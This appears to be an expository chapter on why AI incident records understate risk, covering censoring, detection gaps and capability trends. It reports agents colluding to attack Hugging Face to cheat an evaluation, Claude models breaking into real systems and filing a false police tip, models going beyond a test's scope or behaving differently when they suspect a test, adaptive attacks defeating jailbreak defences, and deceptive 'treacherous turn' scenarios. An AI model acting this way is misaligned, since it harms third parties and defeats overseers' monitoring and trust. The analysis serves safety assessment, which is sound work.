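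For severe failures, then, an assessor has to judge the new conditions before the system has any record in them. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that early in a system's operation, most of the worst-case risk comes from the chance that the safety claim is wrong. (The same kind of doubt dominated the bound for a replacement system.) In one of their examples, an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The worst-case expected failure probability falls to one in 10,000 only after 1,000 demands without an accident, and that is still ten times the claimed rate. A large change in use or surroundings puts the assessor back near the start of this process.

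### What changes as AI models grow more capable?

More capable AI models tend to get longer tasks, wider permissions and less supervision. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure and put the leading model's horizon at about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a deployment record from a year ago would come from models that could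 manage tasks only about a tenth as long.

Longer tasks can raise the number of incidents per task even if the model causes no more incidents per hour of work. Suppose a model causes one incident for every million hours of human work that it replaces. That is one incident per million one-hour tasks, but 27 per million 27-hour tasks. A developer can correct for this by counting incidents per hour of work replaced. The correction fails if long tasks are riskier per hour, for instance because a model spends a day building on an early mistake before anyone checks its work.

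Wider permissions mainly make incidents more severe. An assistant that can only read files can't delete them, however badly it misunderstands an instruction, so its record is little evidence of how much harm the same misunderstanding would do with more access. Less supervision removes a safeguard, as in the example of the approved commands.

When many agents run at once, they may affect each other. A group of 1,200 agents contains about 720,000 possible pairs, and testing agents one at a time covers none of these pairs.

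### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. It accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents began communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat.

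Together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. The record of an earlier, weaker model could hardly have contained such a failure, because it required many agents that could sustain a complicated project for days, running where they could find each other.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in the typical publicly known case from six months earlier, a single agent edited a test or looked at an answer file. Even Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, had initially expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately.

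An incident like this is also hard to turn into a rate. One could count it as one incident or as 700, and the 700 would be far from independent because the agents were influencing one another.

Counting the messages between agents would have been more useful than counting attacks, because a monitor could have detected a change about three days earlier. The agents were expected to exchange no messages, but they exchanged more than a thousand within a few hours of the first one on 8 July. The number of attacks on Hugging Face remained zero until 11 July.

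### Can anyone extrapolate from the trend?

Many properties of AI models change fairly smoothly as the models improve, which gives developers some chance of seeing trouble in advance. METR's time horizon is the best-known example. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

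Forecasts from the trend have also done reasonably well. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. In November Kinniment and colleagues found a horizon of 27 hours, which is within the original range, though the comparison is rough because the task set had changed.

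But the trend may not hold for other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for changes in the pace of progress on several measures of capability. It found faster progress on three, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. On another it found no change, but it had too little earlier data to be confident. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models still do worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

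These are also all trends in capability, and an incident rate need not follow them smoothly. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity increased smoothly too, until the number representing it in the software passed 32,767. Something similar can happen with any harmful act that takes many steps. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each independent and equally likely to succeed, and the attack fails if any step fails.

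| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer that ran 50 complete trials with the weakest of these models would probably see no successful attacks. If it measured the individual steps instead, it would see steady improvement and could estimate when the whole attack would become likely. That is a good reason to extrapolate from the steps of a failure instead of waiting for complete failures. This method works only if the developer has thought of the attack and knows its steps. Measuring the skills of single agents would not have revealed that hundreds of them would cooperate, or that some would risk their own tasks to help the rest.

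## Which failures never enter the record?

An incident counts towards a recorded rate only if it happens, someone notices it and someone writes it down. Statisticians have good methods for handling records in which observation ends before a failure occurs. AI incident records also have other gaps, some of which are much harder to correct.

### When observation stops early

Suppose engineers run ten machines for 1,000 hours. Four fail, after 200, 400, 600 and 800 hours, and the other six are still running when the test ends. Statisticians call the lifetimes of those six right-censored, meaning the engineers know only that they exceed 1,000 hours.

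The four known lifetimes average 500 hours, which is too pessimistic because it leaves out the machines that lasted longest. If the failure rate is constant, the standard estimate divides the failures by all the hours that the machines ran:

4 / (2,000 + 6,000) = 1 failure per 2,000 hours

This works because the engineers chose when to stop without regard to the machines' condition. The usual methods assume that a machine that leaves the test is as likely to fail soon as one of the same age that stays. Suppose instead that an operator listens for rattling and removes three of the four weak machines just before they would have failed. The record then has one failure in about 8,000 hours, a quarter of the true rate, and the three removals look like ordinary censoring. To correct the estimate, the engineers would have to know why each machine left the test.

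Users can distort an AI assistant's record in the same way if they stop giving it a kind of task once those tasks start to go wrong.

### Four reasons for a gap

An AI failure may be missing from the record because nobody noticed it, the people who noticed did not report it, a person or safeguard stopped it first, or the system could not yet cause it. The table covers the first three reasons, with invented figures for an assistant that attempts 1,000 harmful actions in a year.

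| Stage | Number left | Why the others are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,000 | |
| Carried out | 100 | A person or safeguard stopped 900 |
| Noticed | 40 | Nobody noticed 60 |
| Reported | 10 | Nobody reported 30 |

If better safeguards stopped 950 of the attempts and nothing else changed, the number of reports would halve to five. The public would be safer, but the assistant would attempt as much harm as before. The Therac-20's interlocks left this kind of gap in its injury record. A company can fill such a gap by logging every action its safeguards block.

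Detecting a problem is not enough if people then dismiss the warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the training of its Claude models, which practise on many automatically scored tasks. Monitoring software flagged some of these tasks as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly rejected the flags, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

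### Failures the system could not yet cause

If each incident has a chance d of entering the record, we expect dλn recorded incidents in n tasks instead of λn. If none are recorded, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(dn) on the true rate λ. The next table applies this bound to a million tasks with no recorded incidents.

| Chance that an incident would enter the record | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
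|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million tasks |
| 25% | 12 per million |
| 1% | 300 per million |
| 0 | None |

The last row describes a censored failure mode, one that could not appear in the record even if the system had it. Suppose an old model is not skilled enough to break into a company's network, and a developer wants to know the rate λ at which a more skilled successor would do so. The old model will have a clean record with probability 1 whether λ is one in a billion or one in ten. The same is true for every other value of λ, so the record is not evidence for one value over another. An assessor who starts with even odds between two values will still have even odds after the old model completes a trillion tasks.

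The old model's other behaviour might still be relevant. If it often ignored small rules, its successor may be more likely to ignore large ones. But the assessor then has to defend the assumption that the two kinds of behaviour are correlated, since no amount of operation without incidents will test that assumption.

The same problem arises when a system has the skill to cause an incident but never the opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer connects such tests to the internet by default. This is a sensible precaution,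 but clean runs without internet access will not show whether later models would stay within scope if they had it.

### When the record falls and incidents rise

A change in detection can also reverse the recorded trend. Suppose a company's systems cause 100 incidents in one year and 120 in the next, over the same amount of use. The company detects half of them in the first year but only a quarter in the second. Its recorded incidents fall by 40%, from 50 to 30, while the true number rises by 20%.

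A statistical test would not reveal the mistake. If each of 80 recorded incidents were equally likely to fall in either of two years, the second year would have 30 or fewer only about one time in 60. The analyst would correctly conclude that the drop was not due to chance, but might then wrongly conclude that the systems had improved.

If the true number of incidents rises 20% while the share the company detects halves, recorded incidents fall 40%, because 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. A 40% fall in recorded incidents therefore shows a real fall only if the share the company detects is still more than 60% of what it was before.

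Detection can get worse without anyone deciding to relax it. If reviewers read the same number of transcripts each week while use quadruples, the share they read falls by three quarters. Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, when it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems.

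A company that starts looking harder for failures will probably record more incidents at first, even if its systems are improving.

### What AI incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by volunteers and researchers outside government, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which takes these figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, also reports that an OECD monitor has been averaging more than 300 a month.

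The OECD monitor finds almost as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Wei and Heim (2025) explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the OECD's software searches the web for news reports and classifies them, while the AI Incident Database filters cases that members of the public submit. Neither method is likely to find an incident that stayed inside a company.

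The 55% increase in the AI Incident Database could mean that AI systems became more dangerous, that people used them more, or that journalists and volunteers paid more attention. The database doesn't measure exposure, so it can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Pan and colleagues recommend that such registries publish the number of systems in use, the hours spent on tasks or the number of tool calls alongside the incidents.

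Even with exposure data, an analyst would need to know what share of incidents the database captures. Wei and Heim cite such an estimate from civil aviation, where a study found that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the American aviation regulator's reporting systems. At least ten other sources supplement the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that someone else had also submitted.

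### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

An AI developer can keep transcripts of what its models wrote and did, which are a much better source than news reports. But Anthropic's 2026 searches show that incidents in such transcripts can still go unnoticed for months.

The searches began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In each, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional target on a sealed network, but a configuration error had left the network connected to the internet. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed,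 then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations, it initially reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed some. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR. They revealed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

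Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, less severe than the earlier ones, in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around access restrictions. One form was a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent on 18 July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

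The police learned of Claude's false tip from Anthropic 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been in their records all along, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The spam label prevented harm, but it also made people less likely to recognise the tip as an AI incident.

These searches also show how much an incident rate depends on which runs are counted. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. In the UK institute's tests, the figure was 9 in 43, or 21%. The models and tasks differed, but the institute's runs also all had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total includes many runs in which Claude may never have had a chance to reach a real system.

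Anthropic has since installed a classifier, a program that recognises attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them. If it works, fewer incidents will occur. To find out whether the models have also improved, Anthropic will have to count the blocked attempts.

Earlier records had given some warning, because Anthropic had already described milder forms of the two faults it blamed: reasoning that favoured continuing the task and a willingness to cause harm to finish it. In one business simulation, a Claude model had reasoned its way into fixing prices. But Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. The minor failures were a reasonable guide to the kind of failure to expect, but not to its severity.

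### Reporting rules

Wei and Heim studied how nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, report incidents. They identify seven choices in designing an incident reporting system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, what types of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come to count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what happens after a report.

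A reporting system's purpose has the most influence on which incidents go unreported. A system can help people learn from incidents or hold someone responsible for them, but Wei and Heim found that few do both, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report. American aviation separates the two purposes by letting pilots and other staff report problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

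But compulsory reporting is spreading. By November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim, 2026, conference version). California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and creates a hotline for the public. Developers in California have 15 days to report, and a New York law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will allow 72 hours for critical safety incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

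These deadlines help when a company has found an incident and would prefer not to mention it, but they do little for incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so even with a 72-hour deadline, the report would have come about seven months after the event. A false tip caught by a spam filter would probably not count as critical anyway.

Mandatory reporting can even discourage companies from looking for failures, since a company that examines 481 million transcripts may have more to report than one that examines none. Independent audits reduce the advantage of not looking. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

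### Estimating what is missing

An auditor cannot read every transcript but can read a random sample. This works well for common failures. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a rule violation, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten.

Reviewing a random sample of transcripts works badly for finding rare failures. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs. If each run were one transcript among the 481 million, a random 1% sample (4.8 million transcripts) would have only a 7% chance of including any of the seven. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs were over.

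Auditors can do better by concentrating on the riskiest transcripts, as Anthropic's software did when it selected 9.2 million. They then have to check what the software left out. If they read 10,000 of the 472 million unselected transcripts and found nothing, there could still be up to about 142,000 missed incidents by the rule of three. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten missed incidents, they would have to read about a quarter of the unselected transcripts. A better reason to trust the selection is that a model can hardly attack a real website without leaving an address in the transcript, but this reason does not apply to failures that leave no such trace.

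Another method is to plant incidents and count how many the monitors find. Suppose they find 40 out of 50, or 80%. If they have also found 60 real incidents, the true total is probably about 75. The 95% range for the detection rate is 66% to 90%, which puts the total at roughly 67 to 90.

This estimate is accurate only to the extent that planted incidents resemble real ones, and testers can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Anthropic avoided the first problem by testing new monitors on its real incidents. The monitors that review transcripts after a run caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, which they missed because the model's reasoning led them to treat its target as a simulation. Anthropic considered that incident the most worrying, which a simple detection rate would not show.

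The search of 481 million transcripts can be judged in a similar way, against the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. It found all four, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and Anthropic designed this search after studying those four.

A third method compares two independent searches. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations and call it capture-recapture. If one search finds n₁ incidents, another finds n₂, and m are in both, the estimated total is

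N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first search finds 60 incidents and the second finds 50, including 30 of the first 60. The second search caught half of the incidents the first one found. If it also caught half of all incidents, there were 100 in total. The two searches together found 80, so about 20 are missing.

The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious cases. Suppose each search has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 easy incidents and a 10% chance of finding each of 150 hard ones. Each search will find about 60 incidents, and about 42 of those will be found by both. The formula then gives an estimate of 86 incidents, when there are actually 200. Two searches that use the same AI model to read transcripts are especially likely to have this problem. A search by the developer and a set of complaints from outsiders would be more independent, although both would miss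 an incident that left no trace in the transcripts and that no victim noticed.

None of these methods can find a failure that the system has not yet had the skill or the opportunity to cause. To find such failures, testers have to create the opportunity and see what the new model does. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has now added one to its pre-release tests, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

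## What if attackers, or the system itself, adapt?

A reliability-growth model assumes that inputs arrive without regard to where the faults are, so a fault that only a rare input can trigger will rarely cause a failure. An adaptive adversary, which observes the defences and chooses its actions accordingly, searches for that input. If one input in a billion crashes a program, a company that handles a million inputs a day will see a crash about once every three years, but an attacker who has found the input can crash the program every time.

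The adversary is usually a person outside the system, but it could also be the AI model under assessment, if the model behaves well only because someone is watching.

### Counting flaws instead of failures

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or disable it. Few organisations publish how often attackers succeed, so researchers often count reported vulnerabilities instead. A vulnerability discovery model fits a growth curve to these counts, treating each reported vulnerability as a failure.

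The simplest versions assume that people find the easy flaws soon after a release and the hard ones later, so the discovery rate starts high and declines. In the Goel-Okumoto curve, for example, the rate is proportional to the number of flaws still undiscovered. The chance that someone finds a particular flaw in the next t months is then

1 − e^(−t/θ)

where θ is the average time a flaw stays hidden. If θ is 48 months, a flaw has a 22% chance of discovery in the coming year, no matter how long it has already been there. Other models use an S-shaped curve, with a slow start while people learn how the software works.

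The number of reports also depends on how hard people look:

reports per month ≈ undiscovered flaws × search effort × chance that one unit of effort finds a given flaw

The number of flaws reported in a program depends on how hard people search as well as on how many flaws it has. If searchers lose interest, reports will decline even though the program has as many flaws as before.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

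In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a public vulnerability database, as it stood in May 2003, to look for evidence that finding and fixing flaws was making software safer. Rescorla found no significant downward trend in discoveries for four operating systems with 39 to 111 known flaws each. When the flaws were grouped by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

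Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a decline, and the fitted curve implies that people find half of the remaining flaws every 2.8 years. Rescorla thought this estimate was too favourable because the data covered only 1997 to 2002. A program released in 2000 could not contribute flaws more than about three years old, which makes old flaws look scarcer than they are.

Rescorla concluded only that a constant discovery rate was possible. With 39 flaws, a real decline could easily go undetected. But if the rate is nearly constant, publishing a flaw may do more harm than good, because it tells attackers about something they might never have found. Suppose attackers who find a flaw first do 20% more damage in total than they would if a researcher had published it. In Rescorla's model, publishing then reduces expected damage only if attackers had at least an 83% chance of finding the flaw themselves.

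Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, studied a more favourable case, the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority. They traced 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years to the versions that introduced them. The first version studied contained 62% of them. Reports of flaws from that version fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and a drop that large would happen by chance about one time in 1,000.

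Ozment and Schechter tried seven growth models, and only the Musa-Okumoto logarithmic model described earlier made acceptable forecasts. According to this model, reports of original flaws slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42 days. They also used it to estimate that people had found 68% of the original flaws. That figure is hard to interpret, since the model assumes that the flaws never run out.

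The improvement was real but slow. Half of the original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had used a smaller data set to forecast a faster decline, but the additional data showed that the decline started later and was slower.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox. Known flaws per line of code declined in both, although new code was not consistently safer than old code. They caution that recent releases may contain flaws nobody has found. Half of OpenBSD's known flaws had lasted more than 477 days, and a tenth had lasted more than seven years.

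### The count depends on who is looking

None of these studies could measure search effort, which can change a great deal. In 2014, researchers found a notorious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 the project was making three times as many code changes per month and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The paper concludes that a small number of known flaws may only mean that a project makes little effort to find them.

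AI has recently had a larger effect. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025 and 423 in April 2026. A forecast based on 2025 would have been too low by a factor of about 17, because Mozilla had started searching with much better tools. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found roughly 300 of the 423 bugs. One bug that Mozilla disclosed was 20 years old.

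*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model found an even older flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was in code from 1998, when Ozment and Schechter's data begin, and had remained there for 27 years. Normal network traffic would not trigger it, but an attacker could use it to crash machines remotely.

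The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Ozment and Schechter had suggested that the cost of finding a flaw might measure security better than the rate at which people report flaws. The cost of this search is a rough example of such a measure, and it can change suddenly when someone builds a better model.

Mozilla also saw some defences work. Security researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, by tampering with certain shared objects. Mozilla then changed the design to lock those objects, and later saw in its logs that the AI tried this route many times and failed. These failed attempts are better evidence that a defence works than a low count of flaws, because they show that a capable searcher was trying.

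### The honeymoon after a release

Attackers also need time to learn a new system. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs. They compared the wait from a release to its first reported flaw with the wait from the first flaw to the second. The first wait was longer in 62% of releases, though it should usually be shorter if people find the easiest flaws first. Clark and colleagues call this first wait the honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days.

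They attribute the honeymoon mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the code. In 77% of cases the first flaw also affected earlier versions, so it had gone unreported for some time. Honeymoons were also relatively longer when the first flaw was in new code, which attackers had not had a chance to study.

The 62% is less reliable than one would expect from 700 releases, because one old flaw can be the first flaw in several of them. Some releases also contained a flaw that was public before they came out. When Clark and colleagues allowed for these, the median ratio of the first wait to the second fell from 1.54 to 1.0, so the typical release no longer had a honeymoon.

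Even so, the study is a good reason to compare systems at the same age. Researchers reported 66 vulnerabilities in Windows Vista during its first year, compared with 28 in the older Windows XP during its first year. They reported 119 in XP during Vista's first year, so comparing the two over that period would make Vista look like a 45% improvement.

A newly released AI model may also have a honeymoon period. If its first months pass without a successful attack, the model may be hard to attack, or attackers may still be learning how it behaves.

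### When attacks become cheaper

An attacker who wants money will attack a target only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a successful one earns $1 million from any of 100 large firms, $50,000 from any of 10,000 medium firms or $5,000 from any of 100,000 small firms. The expected gain per attempt is then $10,000 for a large firm, $500 for a medium firm and $50 for a small firm.

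| Cost of an attempt | Firms worth attacking | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100 | 1 |
| $200 | 10,100 | 101 |
| $20 | 110,100 | 1,101 |

Break-ins rise about a thousandfold, although no firm's software has changed. The small firms would have had no break-ins until the cost fell below $50, so their records would have given no warning.

Britain saw an increase of this kind in the autumn of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described the same gap. Then on 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, said it had seen "a marked rise"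 in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The NCSC said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI. A company with old, unpatched software could therefore have had a good record in August and been in serious danger by November.

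People disagree about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI in the long run. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more eventually, because they can fix flaws before releasing their software, though the transition may be difficult. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Either way, a company's past incident rate reflects the effort and money attacks used to require.

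### AI defences and adaptive attacks

Defences for AI models have a similar problem. Developers try to stop users from talking a model into forbidden behaviour, and to stop the model from following instructions hidden in web pages or documents. They often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can see what the defence blocks and try something else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

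A low incident rate per attempt can understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If 1% of attempts get past a defence, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who learn from each failure do better still. A defence's exposure is therefore best measured by how much effort skilled attackers have put into breaking it, and even ten million ordinary conversations include very little of that effort.

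### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Outside attackers do not affect how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it. But if the system itself adapts, its ordinary good behaviour may also be misleading.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgment, so engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from years of data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox. It cooperates, and it behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they release it.

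Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because that serves its aims, then stops once it is strong enough to get its way. The accident data in this scenario are accurate, but they record failures of competence, which greater intelligence reduces.

Bostrom also describes versions that don't depend on the AI waiting for its chance. An AI might malfunction in a reassuring way so that engineers think they have learned something and place more trust in its successor, which has similar aims. Another AI might not deceive anyone at first. If it aimed to make its sponsor happy, it would do so by being helpful until it became capable enough to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its early helpfulness would be sincere, and the failure would be censored, as in the previous section.

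### Three explanations of a clean record

An assessor who takes this scenario seriously can use Bayes' theorem to work out how reassuring a clean record should be. Suppose the assessor considers three possibilities. The model may be benign. It may be carelessly misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers did not intend and makes no effort to hide them. Or it may be strategically misaligned, meaning it has such aims but behaves well as long as misbehaving would get it caught.

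| Model | Before the record | Chance of a clean record | After the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 0.90 | 97.2% |
| Carelessly misaligned | 8% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Strategically misaligned | 2% | 0.98 | 2.4% |

To get the last column, the assessor multiplies each prior by the chance of a clean record and divides by the total. For strategic misalignment this is 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.8336, or 2.4%.

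The record is good news overall because it reduces the chance of misalignment from 10% to 2.8%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from ruling out carelessness. Strategic misalignment becomes slightly more likely, since a model trying to look good is more likely to have a spotless record than a benign one that makes honest mistakes. Its share of the assessor's estimated risk of misalignment rises from a fifth to more than four fifths.

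The priors are invented, and someone who starts with a 0.1% probability of strategic misalignment will still be at about 0.1% after seeing the clean record. The important number is the 0.98, because if a strategic model is as likely as a benign one to produce a clean record, a longer record of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

Giving the model a staged opportunity to misbehave might lower the 2.4% probability that it is strategic. Suppose a strategic model would misbehave 70% of the time if it believed the opportunity was real, and a benign model never would. If the model passes, the probability drops to 0.7%. But if a strategic model would recognise the test nine times out of ten and behave, passing lowers the probability only to 2.2%.

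### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

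Models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this belief, models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were being tested and more if they thought they were not.

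Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. Nobody knows how much of the thirtyfold fall in the measured incident rate would carry over to situations that the models believed were real.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In the Mythos 5 incident described earlier, the model's reasoning suggested that its real target was part of a simulation. A developer would need different fixes for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test and a model that behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real, but a combined incident rate would not show which problem the model had.

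### Would a deceptive system slip up first?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has replied to Bostrom that a system with bad aims would probably reveal them before it became good at hiding them, because deception is difficult and an early system would be clumsy at it.

In the example, this is an objection to the 0.98. Suppose a strategic model has a 30% chance, on each of ten occasions, of slipping in a way that people notice. It would have only a 3% chance of a clean record, and a clean record would lower the probability of strategic misalignment from 2% to less than 0.1%.

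The evidence so far partly supports Goertzel. Researchers have caught models taking covert actions, often because the models explained what they were doing in their written reasoning. Anthropic similarly claims that its earlier models could not have concealed misaligned goals. But such arguments apply to clumsy models, and a more capable successor might spend little or no time at that stage. They also depend on someone noticing the slip, and Anthropic's searches of its transcripts showed that serious incidents can go unnoticed for months.

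### The cost of a hypothesis that good behaviour cannot refute

Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, worries instead that Bostrom's treacherous turn argument proves too much. Danaher compares it to a defence of belief in God. Critics argue that some suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and a good God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to judge, since God might have reasons beyond their understanding. Bostrom's argument likewise blocks the step from "this AI seems safe" to "this AI is probably safe".

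If that step is never allowed, it is hard to know where doubt should stop. Danaher points out that an AI clever enough to hide its intelligence, perhaps a self-driving car, might already exist and be waiting to act. One response is that this worry is absurd, like refusing to believe that the sun will rise because past sunrises do not guarantee it, so the idea behind it needs revising. The other is that Bostrom is right, in which case people should be far more worried than he is and should stop developing AI. Danaher thinks the debate needs a clearer standard for which possibilities to take seriously.

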